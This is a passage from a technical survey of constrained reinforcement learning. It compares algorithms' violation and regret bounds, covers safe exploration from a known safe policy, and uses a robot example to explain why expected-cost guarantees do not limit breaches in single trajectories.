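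These terms damp the oscillation. Each episode multiplies the distance from the balance point by about 1 − ηα, apart from errors due to the step size and the unknown model. But the terms also move the balance point. The multiplier λ now stops changing when J(π) − τ = αλ, which is above zero, so the policy that the robot settles on slightly violates the constraint. With α = 0.1, its cost exceeds the limit by about 0.30. With α = 0.01, the excess is only about 0.03, but the oscillation dies out ten times more slowly.

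Because of this trade-off, the strong bound grows almost as fast as K. Müller and colleagues set α to K^(−1/7) and, to bound each of several constraints separately, let the upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier grow like K^(1/14). The excess from regularisation is then of order K^(−1/7) × K^(1/14) = K^(−1/14) per episode, which adds up to K^(13/14), or about K^0.93, over K episodes.

This bound was the first strong one for a primal-dual algorithm of this efficient kind, and it answered a question that Efroni and colleagues had left open. But the average excess it allows per episode falls very slowly. Leaving out constants, it is 0.37 after a million episodes, and reducing it tenfold takes 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. In the experiment, which used parameters chosen by trial, the oscillations died down much sooner. With the parameters from the theorem, Müller and colleagues needed many episodes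 to see any benefit.

*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) improved the rate with another regularised method. A uniform PAC guarantee limits the number of episodes with an error above ε, for every ε at once, so the policies must converge to an optimal one. Zuo and colleagues list the method's strong regret and strong violation as order K^(6/7). At that rate, reducing the average regret or violation per episode tenfold takes 10⁷ times as many episodes.

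### A safety margin that shrinks

Regularisation leaves the robot's expected cost slightly above the threshold, so the learner could use a slightly lower threshold. In the example with α = 0.1, lowering it from 1 to 0.7 moves the balance point to x = ½, where the true expected cost is 1.

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues from February 2026, does this with a margin εₖ that shrinks as the learner gains experience. In episode k it requires an expected cost of at most τ − εₖ, where εₖ and the regularisation weight are both of order k^(−1/6) and the step size is k^(−5/6). The proof bounds the violation in each episode by

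max( 0, optimisation error + estimation error + regularisation error − εₖ ).

The optimisation error falls like k^(−1/3). The estimation and regularisation errors fall like k^(−1/6), the same rate as the margin, so Zuo and colleagues multiply the margin by a constant and a logarithmic factor large enough to cover them. From some episode onwards, the margin exceeds the sum of the errors, and no later episode adds to the violation. The strong violation is therefore constant in K, up to logarithmic factors.

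Earlier algorithms with margins, such as OptPess-PrimalDual, compare the total margin with the total violation. FlexDOME bounds the strong sum because its margin has to cover the error in each episode separately.

The margin reduces reward. Losing k^(−1/6) in episode k adds up to order K^(5/6) over K episodes, which is the order of FlexDOME's strong regret. Zuo and colleagues conclude that changing the decay rates alone can't reduce this regret to order √K.

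"Near-constant" means that the bound barely grows with K, but the constant is very large. The proof allows for the largest possible violation, H, in every episode until the margin falls below half the Slater gap. Until then, the margin can be so large that no policy satisfies the tightened constraint. This takes on the order of (H³C)³ episodes, where C is another factor that depends on the numbers of states, actions, steps and constraints. Even with C = 1, that is a billion episodes for H = 10.

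In experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied FlexDOME's margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical margin was too cautious. On random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, this version kept the violation near zero, while Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm and an unregularised one both accumulated more violation. When the threshold was fixed, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm. Removing the regularisation brought back the oscillations even with a margin. The results are encouraging for the design, but the theorem doesn't cover a margin that small.

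### Giving no credit for safe episodes

With regularisation, the Lagrange multiplier still rises and falls gradually. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* instead proposes an algorithm, CPD-PO, that switches the multiplier between two values. In each episode, CPD-PO computes an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost. If the estimate is within the threshold, the multiplier is zero. Otherwise it is (H + 1)/g, where g is the largest margin by which any policy stays below the threshold. The multiplier depends only on the current policy, so a safe episode doesn't lower it for later ones.

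This supplies what the standard proof lacked, a Lagrange multiplier that is large in unsafe episodes and zero in safe ones. Ignoring estimation errors, we can compare π* with πₖ under the multiplier for episode k. If πₖ is safe, the multiplier is zero and V(πₖ) is at most V(π*). If πₖ is unsafe, the multiplier exceeds λ* by at least 1/g, because λ* is at most H/g. The penalized value of πₖ then falls short of V(π*) by at least (J(πₖ) − τ)/g. The shortfall is never negative, so no episode can offset another. The policy update limits the sum of the shortfalls to order √K, so the strong violation is also of order √K. The same argument bounds the strong regret.

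For the robot, the high price is 11. With η = 0.01 and a known model, a mirror ascent step raises the log-odds of the short route by 0.06 when x is at most ½ and lowers them by 0.16 when x is above ½. As a result, x stays close to ½ and the excess cost never goes above 0.03. With the gradual price, the excess cost reached 1 in every cycle.

The dual variable can jump between episodes, so CPD-PO updates the policy using a method designed for MDPs in which an adversary chooses the losses, with extra bonuses for exploration. This method improves the policy state by state and doesn't require solving a linear program.

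This efficiency comes with a larger constant in the violation bound, which is of order H³X√(AK), where X counts each state separately for every step. In OptCMDP's notation, this is H⁴S√(AK), or H² times the corrected OptCMDP bound. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound falls below the trivial limit KH only after 400 million episodes, compared with 40,000 for OptCMDP.

### Large state spaces

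All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they guarantee nothing when there are too many states to list. Linear CMDPs avoid this by describing each state and action with d known features and assuming that costs, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Yu and colleagues proved their √K strong bound for this setting in October 2026, allowing costs to change arbitrarily between episodes.

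The algorithm adds up only the positive estimated violations, so safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones. In each episode, it also subtracts a small stabilising term from this running total, Z. The penalty weight on the constraint grows exponentially with Z, and it affects the policy update only in episodes where the estimated cost is above the threshold.

The exponential removes the need for a strictly safe policy. In the proof, regret plus e^(γZ) is at most of order √K, where γ is of order 1/(H√K). Regret is at least −HK, so e^(γZ) is at most about HK. Taking logarithms gives Z ≤ ln(HK)/γ, which is of order √K up to a logarithmic factor. The stabilising terms also sum to order √K, so the positive estimated violations do too. The Slater gap was needed to keep the optimal dual variable small, which this argument doesn't require.

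The full bound is of order √(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴, with no dependence on the number of states. The regret bound is of the same order, but it is a weak bound. The main restriction is that the learner must see the entire cost function after each episode, as in the setting of Zhu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues say that a modified version works for fixed random costs that the learner sees only along its trajectory.

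If the features are unknown too, the learner has to explore to find them, and it matters which policies the bound counts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, prove a strong violation bound of order √K for the policies their algorithm returns. When they also count the random actions the algorithm takes to explore, the bound rises to K^(7/8). Even this leaves out the steps the agent takes to reach the states where it explores, and a robot could collide with something during any of them.

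### Which policy to keep at the end

Oscillation also matters after learning. A weak bound covers the mixture policy, which picks one of the K learned policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy and that any one of them may violate the constraint badly. If the alternating robot draws a new policy for every episode, its expected cost is 1, as required. If it draws once and keeps that policy, it has a 50% chance of taking the short route in every episode.

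In practice people keep the final policy, and a last-iterate guarantee means that this policy is nearly optimal and nearly safe. The regularised methods have such guarantees because their policies converge. CPD-PO and the algorithm of Yu and colleagues lack one, although their strong bounds limit the average excess.

Recent work has made last-iterate convergence faster. For a known CMDP, Müller and colleagues' method needs on the order of ε^(−10) updates to get within ε of the optimum. Lu and colleagues' method needs on the order of ε^(−3.5) in a related setting with discounted rewards and no fixed horizon. When tested on a constrained choice between two actions, much like the robot's, it converged while an unregularised method oscillated.

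*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed to reach error ε in an unknown CMDP from ε^(−14) to ε^(−6), and extends the guarantee to linear CMDPs. Halving the error still multiplies the number of episodes by 64, compared with more than 16,000 at the old rate.

The table compares the main algorithms. "Gap" means that a strictly safe policy must exist and that the algorithm's settings depend on that policy's Slater gap.

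| Algorithm | Strong violation | Regret | Last-iterate guarantee | Main assumptions | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | √K, strong | no | some safe policy exists | a linear program in every episode |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | no bound; weak violation is √K | √K, weak | no | gap | policy evaluation |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93, strong | yes | gap | policy evaluation |
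| Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7), strong | yes | a strictly safe policy exists | policy-gradient updates |
| CPD-PO | √K | √K, strong | no | gap | policy evaluation and state-by-state updates |
| FlexDOME | constant, up to logarithms | K^(5/6), strong | yes | gap | policy evaluation |
| Yu and colleagues | √K | √K, weak | no | known linear features, full cost feedback | independent of the number of states, but grows with K in every episode |

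None of these algorithms has both regret of order √K and a last-iterate guarantee. For a small CMDP, OptCMDP's theoretical guarantees are still hard to beat. When its linear programs are too large to solve, the choice is between CPD-PO's better rate and the regularised methods' guarantee for the final policy.

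## Can the constraint hold in every episode of learning?

The constraint can hold in every episode, with high probability, if the learner starts out knowing a strictly safe policy. It can follow that policy while its estimates are poor, and the policy's margin below the threshold leaves room to try other policies. A learner that knows no such policy may exceed the threshold early on, but its total violation can still stay below a constant.

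### Why the learner needs a safe policy to start from

Suppose the robot faces two routes that look the same. One has zero cost, and the other is crowded with probability 0.3, which gives it an expected cost of 3. The threshold is still 1. If the robot takes the left route with probability x in its first episode, its expected cost is 3x if the left route is the costly one and 3(1 − x) if the right one is. Staying within the threshold requires x ≤ 1/3 in the first case and x ≥ 2/3 in the second. Every choice of x therefore breaks the constraint in at least one case, and the robot has no data yet to tell the cases apart.

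Knowing a safe policy doesn't help much if the policy has no margin. If the robot knows a route that costs exactly 1, giving any probability to an untried route could push the expected cost above 1. The robot would have to stay on the known route forever and lose the same amount of reward in every episode. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* that, in general, any learner that stays within the threshold in every round with high probability has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This result no longer applies if the learner knows a strictly safe strategy.

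The original robot has such a strategy, because its long route costs nothing. No episode can cost more than 10, so the robot can take the short route with probability 0.1 in its first episode and be sure that the expected cost is at most 1. Data from those trips let it raise the probability.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) defends the assumption by pointing out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. A delivery robot can stay in its depot, but a controller for an aircraft in flight has no such option. The guarantees also depend on the policy actually being safe, because the learner will run it even if its true cost is above the threshold.

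### How OptPess-LP works

Two earlier algorithms, C-UCRL and AlwaysSafe, satisfied the constraint throughout learning, but C-UCRL had to know the transition probabilities and AlwaysSafe had no regret bound. OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, was the first algorithm to combine zero violation with slowly growing regret, according to *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

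OptPess-LP starts with a strictly safe policy π₀ and its expected cost c₀, so it also knows the Slater gap g = τ − c₀. In each episode it does the following:

1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from earlier visits. For an action that the agent has tried n times in a given state and step, the half-width of each confidence interval is β = √(Z/n), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ).
2. Raise every estimated cost by (1 + HS)β.
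3. Calculate the expected cost of π₀ under the raised costs. If it is at least halfway from c₀ to τ, run π₀ in this episode.
4. Otherwise, keep all policies whose expected cost under the raised costs is at most τ.
5. Among these, run the one with the highest expected reward, using optimistic reward estimates. A linear program with about SAH variables finds it.

Step 2 adds an amount to the costs to cover the errors in the costs and transitions, whereas OptCMDP-bonus subtracts a similar amount. So if the intervals contain the true values, the calculated cost of every policy is at least its true cost, and every policy that remains after step 4 is safe.

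Under the theorem, J(πₖ) ≤ τ for all k from 1 to K with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that at least one of the K policies has an expected cost above τ. But J(πₖ) is an average, and the robot still incurs a cost of 10 on every crowded trip.

The next table shows the effect of pessimism on a robot that knows everything except how often the short route is crowded. As before, a fifth of its trips were crowded and the interval is 0.2 ± 1/√n. The robot now plans with the top of the interval.

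| Trips on the short route so far | Highest plausible crowding probability | Probability x of the short route | True expected cost | Reward lost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 2,500 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

This robot approaches the threshold from below, whereas the optimistic robot approached it from above. The estimation error now reduces the total reward by about 6,000 over the roughly 22,000 episodes it takes to make 10,000 short trips.

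### Why a small gap is expensive

OptPess-LP has a regret bound of order H³√(S³AK)/g, which is H/g times the bound Liu and colleagues give for OptCMDP. The extra factor arises because the learner has to compensate for its pessimism.

If the raised costs overstate the cost of the best safe policy π* by e, its estimated cost is τ + e and it fails the test. The learner can still mix π* with π₀. If the estimate for π₀ is accurate, the mixture passes when π₀ has a share of at least e/(g + e). With e = 0.1, this share is 9% for g = 1, 50% for g = 0.1 and 91% for g = 0.01. Each episode on π₀ can lose up to H in reward, so the mixture loses at most about eH/g on average per episode. The ratio H/g is also the upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier from the previous section, because both measure how much reward a unit of expected cost can be worth.

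The regret proof requires the mixture's estimated value to be at least the true value of π*. OptPess-LP achieves this with a reward bonus 1 + 4H/g times as large as the amount it adds to costs. With H = 10, this factor is 41 when g = 1 and 401 when g = 0.1.

A small gap also prolongs the phase in which the learner only runs π₀. The theorem limits this phase to the order of H⁴S³A/g² episodes when g is below 1. In a simple case with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, g = 1, δ = 0.05 and a billion planned episodes, the added costs don't fall below half the gap until about 140 million episodes, even if π₀ visits the same states every time and its estimates are perfect. The learner runs only π₀ until then, so nothing it has learned increases its reward.

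### Less pessimism

An algorithm can be safe with a smaller addition to the costs, and later work has mostly looked for ways to reduce this addition. DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration, 2022) chooses a policy and a plausible model together, as OptCMDP does, but with raised costs. It is optimistic about the rewards and the model and pessimistic about the costs. This reduces the factor √(S³) in the regret to S.

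DOPE+, by Yu, Lee and colleagues, also saves a factor of √H. At every step, DOPE allows for the possibility that a wrongly predicted next state changes the remaining cost by H. But the total cost of an episode is at most H, so the remaining cost can't vary that much at every step. Yu, Lee and colleagues prove that the variances at the steps add up to at most 2H², whereas the simple argument gives H³. They can then multiply the transition error by 8√H instead of 2H.

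This is no improvement for short episodes, since 8√H is smaller than 2H only when H is above 16. DOPE+ adds further terms to the costs, one with a constant of 10,000. In an experiment with three states, H = 30 and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. Yu, Lee and colleagues also repaired a small flaw in DOPE, whose proof requires that the added costs never grow as data comes in, although they sometimes can.

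For both algorithms, as for OptPess-LP, zero violation means that with high probability the policy's expected cost is at most τ in every episode.

### Large state spaces

The linear programs in these algorithms grow with the number of states. For linear CMDPs, which describe states and actions by d features, an earlier method with violation of order √K avoided these programs but needed on the order of K^H computations, which is 10³⁰ for a thousand episodes of ten steps. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) proposed OPSE-LCMDP in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. It is the first efficient algorithm for linear CMDPs that satisfies the constraint in every episode and has regret of order √K.

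The difficulty was deciding when to run the safe policy. Earlier work on safe learning with features mostly treated one-step problems, where a safe action is a single vector and the learner can build its cost estimate around it. A policy for a whole episode has no such simple form. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues instead run the safe policy whenever the uncertainty about its cost exceeds half the gap. Each run reduces that uncertainty, and in the one-step version they prove that the number of such runs grows only logarithmically with K.

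In all other episodes, the algorithm chooses actions at random, favouring those with a high score. The score combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of cost, and a bisection search finds the right weight between the two. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states. The regret bound has a leading term of √(d⁵H⁸K)/g, which grows with the fourth power of the horizon H.

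### Tossing a coin before each episode

Stradi and colleagues study a harder problem in which an adversary may change the rewards in every episode, while the costs come from a fixed distribution. The learner sees only the rewards and costs along its own trajectory. Their algorithm S-OPS has no initial phase on the safe policy. Before each episode, it picks a promising policy using optimistic cost estimates and calculates a pessimistic upper limit w on that policy's expected cost. If w is above τ, it tosses a coin and runs the safe policy π₀ with probability

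(w − τ)/(w − c₀),

and otherwise the promising one. This makes the overall expected cost at most τ, since it is the probability at which the mixture of w and c₀ comes to exactly τ. At the start w = H = 10, so the robot stays on the long route with probability 0.9. After 100 short trips w is 3 and the probability is 2/3, as in the table.

Zero violation here means that the expected cost, calculated before the coin toss, stays within the threshold. The policy that S-OPS then runs for the whole episode may have an expected cost well above the threshold. For the robot this makes no practical difference, because choosing a route at random at the first step produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities. But an inspector who looked only at which policy ran in each episode would find that a third of the episodes at that stage used "always short", which has an expected cost of 2.

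The original regret bound for S-OPS grows with 1/g² when the gap g is below 1. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* later reduced this to 1/g for the same algorithm. The improved proof gives less weight to the uncertainty of policies with very uncertain costs, because they rarely run. It also needs only an upper bound on the cost of π₀, whereas the original analysis assumed the exact value.

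The same work introduces MA-OPS, which searches for a better safe policy before maximizing reward, because the known policy may have a tiny gap g while another policy has a much larger one. Let G be the largest gap of any policy. MA-OPS repeatedly calculates an optimistic estimate of G and a pessimistic estimate of the gap of the policy that seems to achieve it. The search stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, and MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the new policy in place of π₀. During the search, MA-OPS chooses randomly between the new policy and π₀ to keep the expected cost within the threshold.

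The leading term of the regret is then proportional to √K/G instead of √K/g, and there is an added one-off term proportional to 1/(gG). With g = 0.01 and G = 1, the part that grows with K is 100 times smaller. However, the search can take up to the order of H²X²A/(gG) episodes, where X counts each state separately for every step. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 400 million episodes for the same g and G.

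No algorithm that is safe in every episode can do much better. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves a lower bound with the same dependence on K, g and G. The robot example illustrates the √K part. Suppose the short route is crowded with probability 0.1, so that always taking it has a cost of exactly 1 and is the best safe policy. After 10,000 trips, the standard error of the robot's estimate of this probability is 0.003, so it can't reliably tell 0.1 from 0.103. To be safe in both cases, it has to take the long route about 3% of the time, which loses about 1,750 in reward over 10,000 episodes. If the long route had a cost of 0.9, so that the largest gap was only 0.1, the robot would have to take it 23% of the time and would lose about eight times as much.

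Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues had left open whether a safe algorithm could avoid dividing √K by the gap. The two cases in this argument have the same rewards and differ only in their costs, so the answer seems to be no, at least for the largest gap G.

### When the learner knows no safe policy

Liu and colleagues also proposed OptPess-PrimalDual, which needs to know the expected cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It works like the dual algorithm in the previous section, with optimistic cost estimates and backward induction, but it tightens the constraint to J(π) + εₖ ≤ τ. The margin εₖ shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Adding up the updates of the Lagrange multiplier gives

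Σ ( J(πₖ) − τ ) ≤ estimation errors + multiplier at the end − Σ εₖ.

The estimation errors and the multiplier both grow like √K, and so does the sum of the margins. Liu and colleagues chose εₖ large enough for the margins to cancel this growth, so the bound on the violation doesn't depend on K.

This bound covers only weak violation. Once the margin is small, the robot alternates between its two routes, as it did under the dual algorithm. Nearly half its episodes then have an expected cost of 2, so the strong violation keeps growing with K, unlike FlexDOME's.

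The constant is also very large. It is roughly H times the number of episodes before the margin falls to half the gap, which is about 170 billion episodes with the formula for εₖ and the example above.

CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, bounds the strong violation by a constant and assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists. It first ignores reward and tries to minimize cost. This search ends when the total observed cost is too far below the threshold to be explained by luck and learning errors. S-OPS then takes over, using a random choice among the policies tried so far as π₀. With high probability, all violation therefore happens during the initial search, which lasts at most on the order of 1/G⁴ episodes. For a system that can start learning in a simulator or under close supervision, this guarantee is more useful than one that allows the same total violation at any time.

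### Zero violation only for the final policy

Some zero-violation guarantees apply only to the policy returned after learning and don't limit violations during the learning episodes. Liu, Li and Yang study how many episodes a learner needs before it can return a good policy, and they distinguish two goals. Both allow the returned policy to earn up to ε less than π*. Relaxed feasibility also allows its expected cost to exceed the threshold τ by up to ε, while strict feasibility requires that cost to be at most τ.

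Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as learning an MDP without constraints. Strict feasibility takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²G²). For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 4 million episodes. The second gives 400 million if G = 1 and 40 billion if G = 0.1.

The gap appears squared because the learner has to aim below the threshold. Lowering the threshold by Δ can reduce the reward by up to ΔH/G, so Liu, Li and Yang set Δ = Gε/(2H) to keep this loss within ε/2. The average estimation error must then be smaller than Δ. This error shrinks like √(SAH³/K), so K has to be of order SAH³/Δ², which gives the strict formula. A known lower bound has the same form, even for learners that can test any action in any state without first having to reach it.

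The returned policy is a random choice among all the policies the learner ran, and only their average cost is at most τ. Early policies may be unsafe, and so may the episodes in which the learner ran them.

The table lists what each guarantee covers and shows only the leading terms of the bounds. Each guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, or at least 1 minus a small multiple of δ.

| Algorithm | Safe policy known at the start? | What the violation guarantee covers | Regret |
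|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | yes | zero, for the policy in every episode | H³√(S³AK)/g |
| DOPE | yes | zero, for the policy in every episode | H³S√(AK)/g |
| DOPE+ | yes | zero, for the policy in every episode | H^2.5·S√(AK)/g |
| OPSE-LCMDP | yes | zero, for the policy in every episode | √(d⁵H⁸K)/g |
| S-OPS | yes | zero, for the coin toss in every episode | H²X√(AK)/g |
| MA-OPS | yes | zero, for the coin toss in every episode | H²X√(AK)/G |
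| OptPess-PrimalDual | no, only its cost | constant weak violation | H³√(S³AK)/g |
| CV-OPS | no | constant strong violation, all in the initial search | H³X√(AK)/min(G, G²) |
| Liu, Li and Yang, strict | no, only the gap G | zero, for the returned mixture | at most ε per episode for the returned mixture |

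## What does a violation bound say about a single trajectory?

A violation bound limits the expected costs of the policies that a learner runs, so it only loosely restricts the cost of any single trajectory. The robot with two routes can satisfy its constraint in every one of 10,000 episodes and still have about 1,000 trajectories that cost 10, ten times the threshold τ.

Let the trajectory threshold d be a limit on the realized cost C of one episode. A breach is a trajectory with C > d. A chance constraint requires the probability of a breach to be at most some small p. The robot's trajectories have cost 0 or 10, so if d = 5, a breach is a trip on the short route when it is crowded.

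### What the bounds average and what they set aside

Much of the randomness in a learner's run arises within the episode, from whether the route is crowded and which action the policy samples. The expected cost J(π) averages over this randomness.

The policy also changes from one episode to the next, and only the weak sum lets slack in one episode offset a violation in another. But both sums use the expected cost J, which averages over trajectories, so even the strong sum doesn't measure how much cost varies between trajectories of the same policy.

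The theorems don't average over the chance that the data mislead the learner. They set it aside, in the confidence parameter δ.

A task with two steps shows how much J can hide. At each step the agent can rush, which costs 1, or wait, which costs 0. Consider three policies:

- toss a coin at each step to decide whether to rush;
- toss a coin once, and do the same thing at both steps;
- rush at exactly one of the two steps, and toss a coin to decide which.

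Under all three policies, the agent rushes at each step with probability ½, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost, 1. But the probability that the trajectory costs 2 is ¼ for the first policy, ½ for the second and zero for the third. A linear program over occupancy measures, like the one in OptCMDP, cannot distinguish the third from the other two. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give this as a reason chance constraints are hard to handle. These constraints depend on the distribution of whole trajectories, not on a sum of expected costs per step.

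### Confidence is not breach probability

OptPess-LP, for example, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that J(πₖ) ≤ τ in all K episodes. Here 1 − δ is the confidence in a statement about averages, not about the realized cost C of a single trajectory. So "zero violation with probability 95%" doesn't mean that 95% of trajectories stay within the limit, though it is easy to misread that way. Liu and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, describe their aim as "absolute safety with high probability", which a reader could easily take as a promise about trajectories.

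In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish a bound on expected cost from a bound on the cost of each trajectory. Their algorithm, SBSRL, controls systems with continuous states, such as a car. It randomly draws many possible models of the system and only runs policies whose expected cost is below the threshold, by a margin, in every model. If the sample is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the real system, so the policy's expected cost is below the threshold there too. The theorem covers every episode and the final policy, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But they note in an appendix that the constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", where d is the expected-cost threshold. They explain that the probability 1 − 2δ refers to the randomness of learning and of drawing the models.

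In their experiments, too, Vignola and colleagues measure safety as an average, estimating the expected cost in each training episode by averaging over separate test trajectories. They also ran SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost, and plotted the mean over three runs. A curve below the threshold in such a plot is good evidence about the average, but the runs could still include some hard collisions.

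A guarantee about trajectories needs two separate probabilities:

with confidence at least 1 − δ, the policy's breach probability is at most p.

Lu and Yi prove a theorem of this form, writing δ for the permitted breach probability (p here) and ζ for the confidence parameter. Scenario optimisation, an older method from control engineering, also separates the breach probability from the confidence. It samples scenarios from a distribution and makes a decision that satisfies the constraints in all of them. According to Vignola and colleagues, with high confidence, that decision has a small probability of violating the constraints in a new scenario from the same distribution.

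The CMDP theorems give a confidence level 1 − δ for the bound on expected cost, but no probability p for individual trajectories. Collecting more data or choosing a smaller δ makes it more certain that J(πₖ) ≤ τ, but neither changes the trajectories of a policy that already satisfies this constraint.

### Zero violation and a thousand breaches

The robot's best safe policy, which takes the short route half the time, has an expected cost of exactly 1. Each trajectory has a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 0 otherwise. A robot that already knew this policy and ran it for 10,000 episodes would have no regret and no violation, weak or strong. It would still have 1,000 breaches on average, and between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of such runs.

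Learning changes the share of episodes with a breach only slightly. The optimistic robot from earlier made 10,000 short trips in about 18,000 episodes. About 2,000 of those trips were crowded, so it had a breach in 11% of episodes. The pessimistic robot needed about 22,000 episodes to make as many short trips, so its breach rate was 9%. The rates are this close even though the first robot exceeded τ in nearly every episode and the second never did.

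Learned controllers can also keep their average cost within a limit while far exceeding it in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested standard algorithms on simulated robots that must reach goals among hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on its expected total cost is 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and compared the average cost of all the episodes with the average of the ten costliest. On one task, policies trained with the algorithm CPO had a mean cost of 19, but their costliest tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another, policies trained with SAC-Lagrangian averaged 8 overall and 76 in the costliest tenth. Even a method designed to penalise the costliest outcomes averaged 20 overall and 204 in the costliest tenth on that second task.

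Costs can't be negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can average at most ten times the overall mean, and only if all the other episodes have zero cost. The last two results come close to this limit. A tenth of the episodes accounted for about 95% of the cost under SAC-Lagrangian and practically all of it under the other method. The robot had the same pattern, with many trips at zero cost and a few at very high cost.

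These policies are neural networks, and the theorems for small CMDPs don't cover them. The gap isn't always this large. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 2.9 and a worst tenth of 6.1, both well under 25. But the algorithm isn't designed to keep the gap small. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the Lagrange multiplier depends only on the mean cost, so two policies with the same mean get the same penalty even if their costs are spread differently.

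The same problem arises at single steps within the trajectory. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions.

### The best cap that an average can give

An expected cost does put some limit on the chance of a breach, because very costly trajectories can't be common if the average is low. Markov's inequality makes this precise. Let I be 1 if C ≥ d and 0 otherwise. Costs are never negative, so C is always at least d × I: if I is 0 this is obvious, and if I is 1 then C is at least d by definition. Taking the average of both sides gives J ≥ d × P(C ≥ d), and so

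P(C ≥ d) ≤ J/d.

A breach requires C > d, so J/d also caps the probability of a breach. The table shows the cap for the robot's threshold τ = 1. The last column describes another policy that satisfies the constraint and comes close to the cap.

| Trajectory threshold d | Highest breach probability that J ≤ 1 allows | Breach probability of the half-and-half robot | A policy close to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
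| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | costs 1.01 with probability 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | costs 2.01 with probability 0.497 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | costs 5.01 with probability 0.199 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | costs 9.01 with probability 0.11 |

In the top row, where d equals τ, the inequality gives no information. A policy whose trajectories cost 1.01 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise has an expected cost of 0.9999. It satisfies the constraint that expected cost be at most 1, even though 99% of its trajectories cost more than 1. The constraint therefore does not ensure that cost is usually at most 1.

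No proof that assumes only J ≤ τ can improve the cap, because the policies in the last column satisfy that constraint and reach the cap. Tetteh and Fleming's illustration also reaches it. In their example, 90 episodes cost 0 and 10 cost 100, for a mean of 10. Markov's inequality allows at most a tenth of episodes to cost 100 or more, and exactly a tenth of these do.

The confidence parameter enters as a separate term. Suppose a theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that J(πₖ) ≤ τ in every episode. Before learning starts, the probability of a breach in episode k is then at most

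δ + τ/d.

The data are misleading with probability at most δ, and otherwise Markov's inequality applies. With d = 5 and δ = 0.05, the cap is 0.25. Lowering δ to one in a million reduces the cap only to 0.200001, because the remaining 0.2 is τ/d, which does not shrink with more learning. Lowering τ would reduce it, but the learner would then be solving a different, more restrictive problem.

The same reasoning applies when the violation isn't zero. Adding up Markov's inequality over the run, with J(πₖ) written as τ plus the excess, gives

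expected number of breaches ≤ ( Kτ + weak violation )/d.

Suppose a theorem limits the violation to 10√K, and again let d = 5. Over 10,000 episodes, the violation can reach 1,000, so the cap is 2,200 breaches, compared with 2,000 if the violation is zero. Over a million episodes, the caps are 202,000 and 200,000. Lowering the violation from order √K to zero therefore reduces the cap by only 200 breaches in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

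### The reverse doesn't hold either

A policy can satisfy a chance constraint and still violate the expected-cost constraint, so the chance constraint isn't simply the stricter of the two. Suppose τ = 1, the threshold d is 5, and every trajectory under a policy has cost 3. The policy never has a breach, so it satisfies every chance constraint at that threshold, but its expected cost is three times τ. A CMDP learner would have to reject it and might choose the half-and-half policy, which has a breach in a tenth of its episodes.

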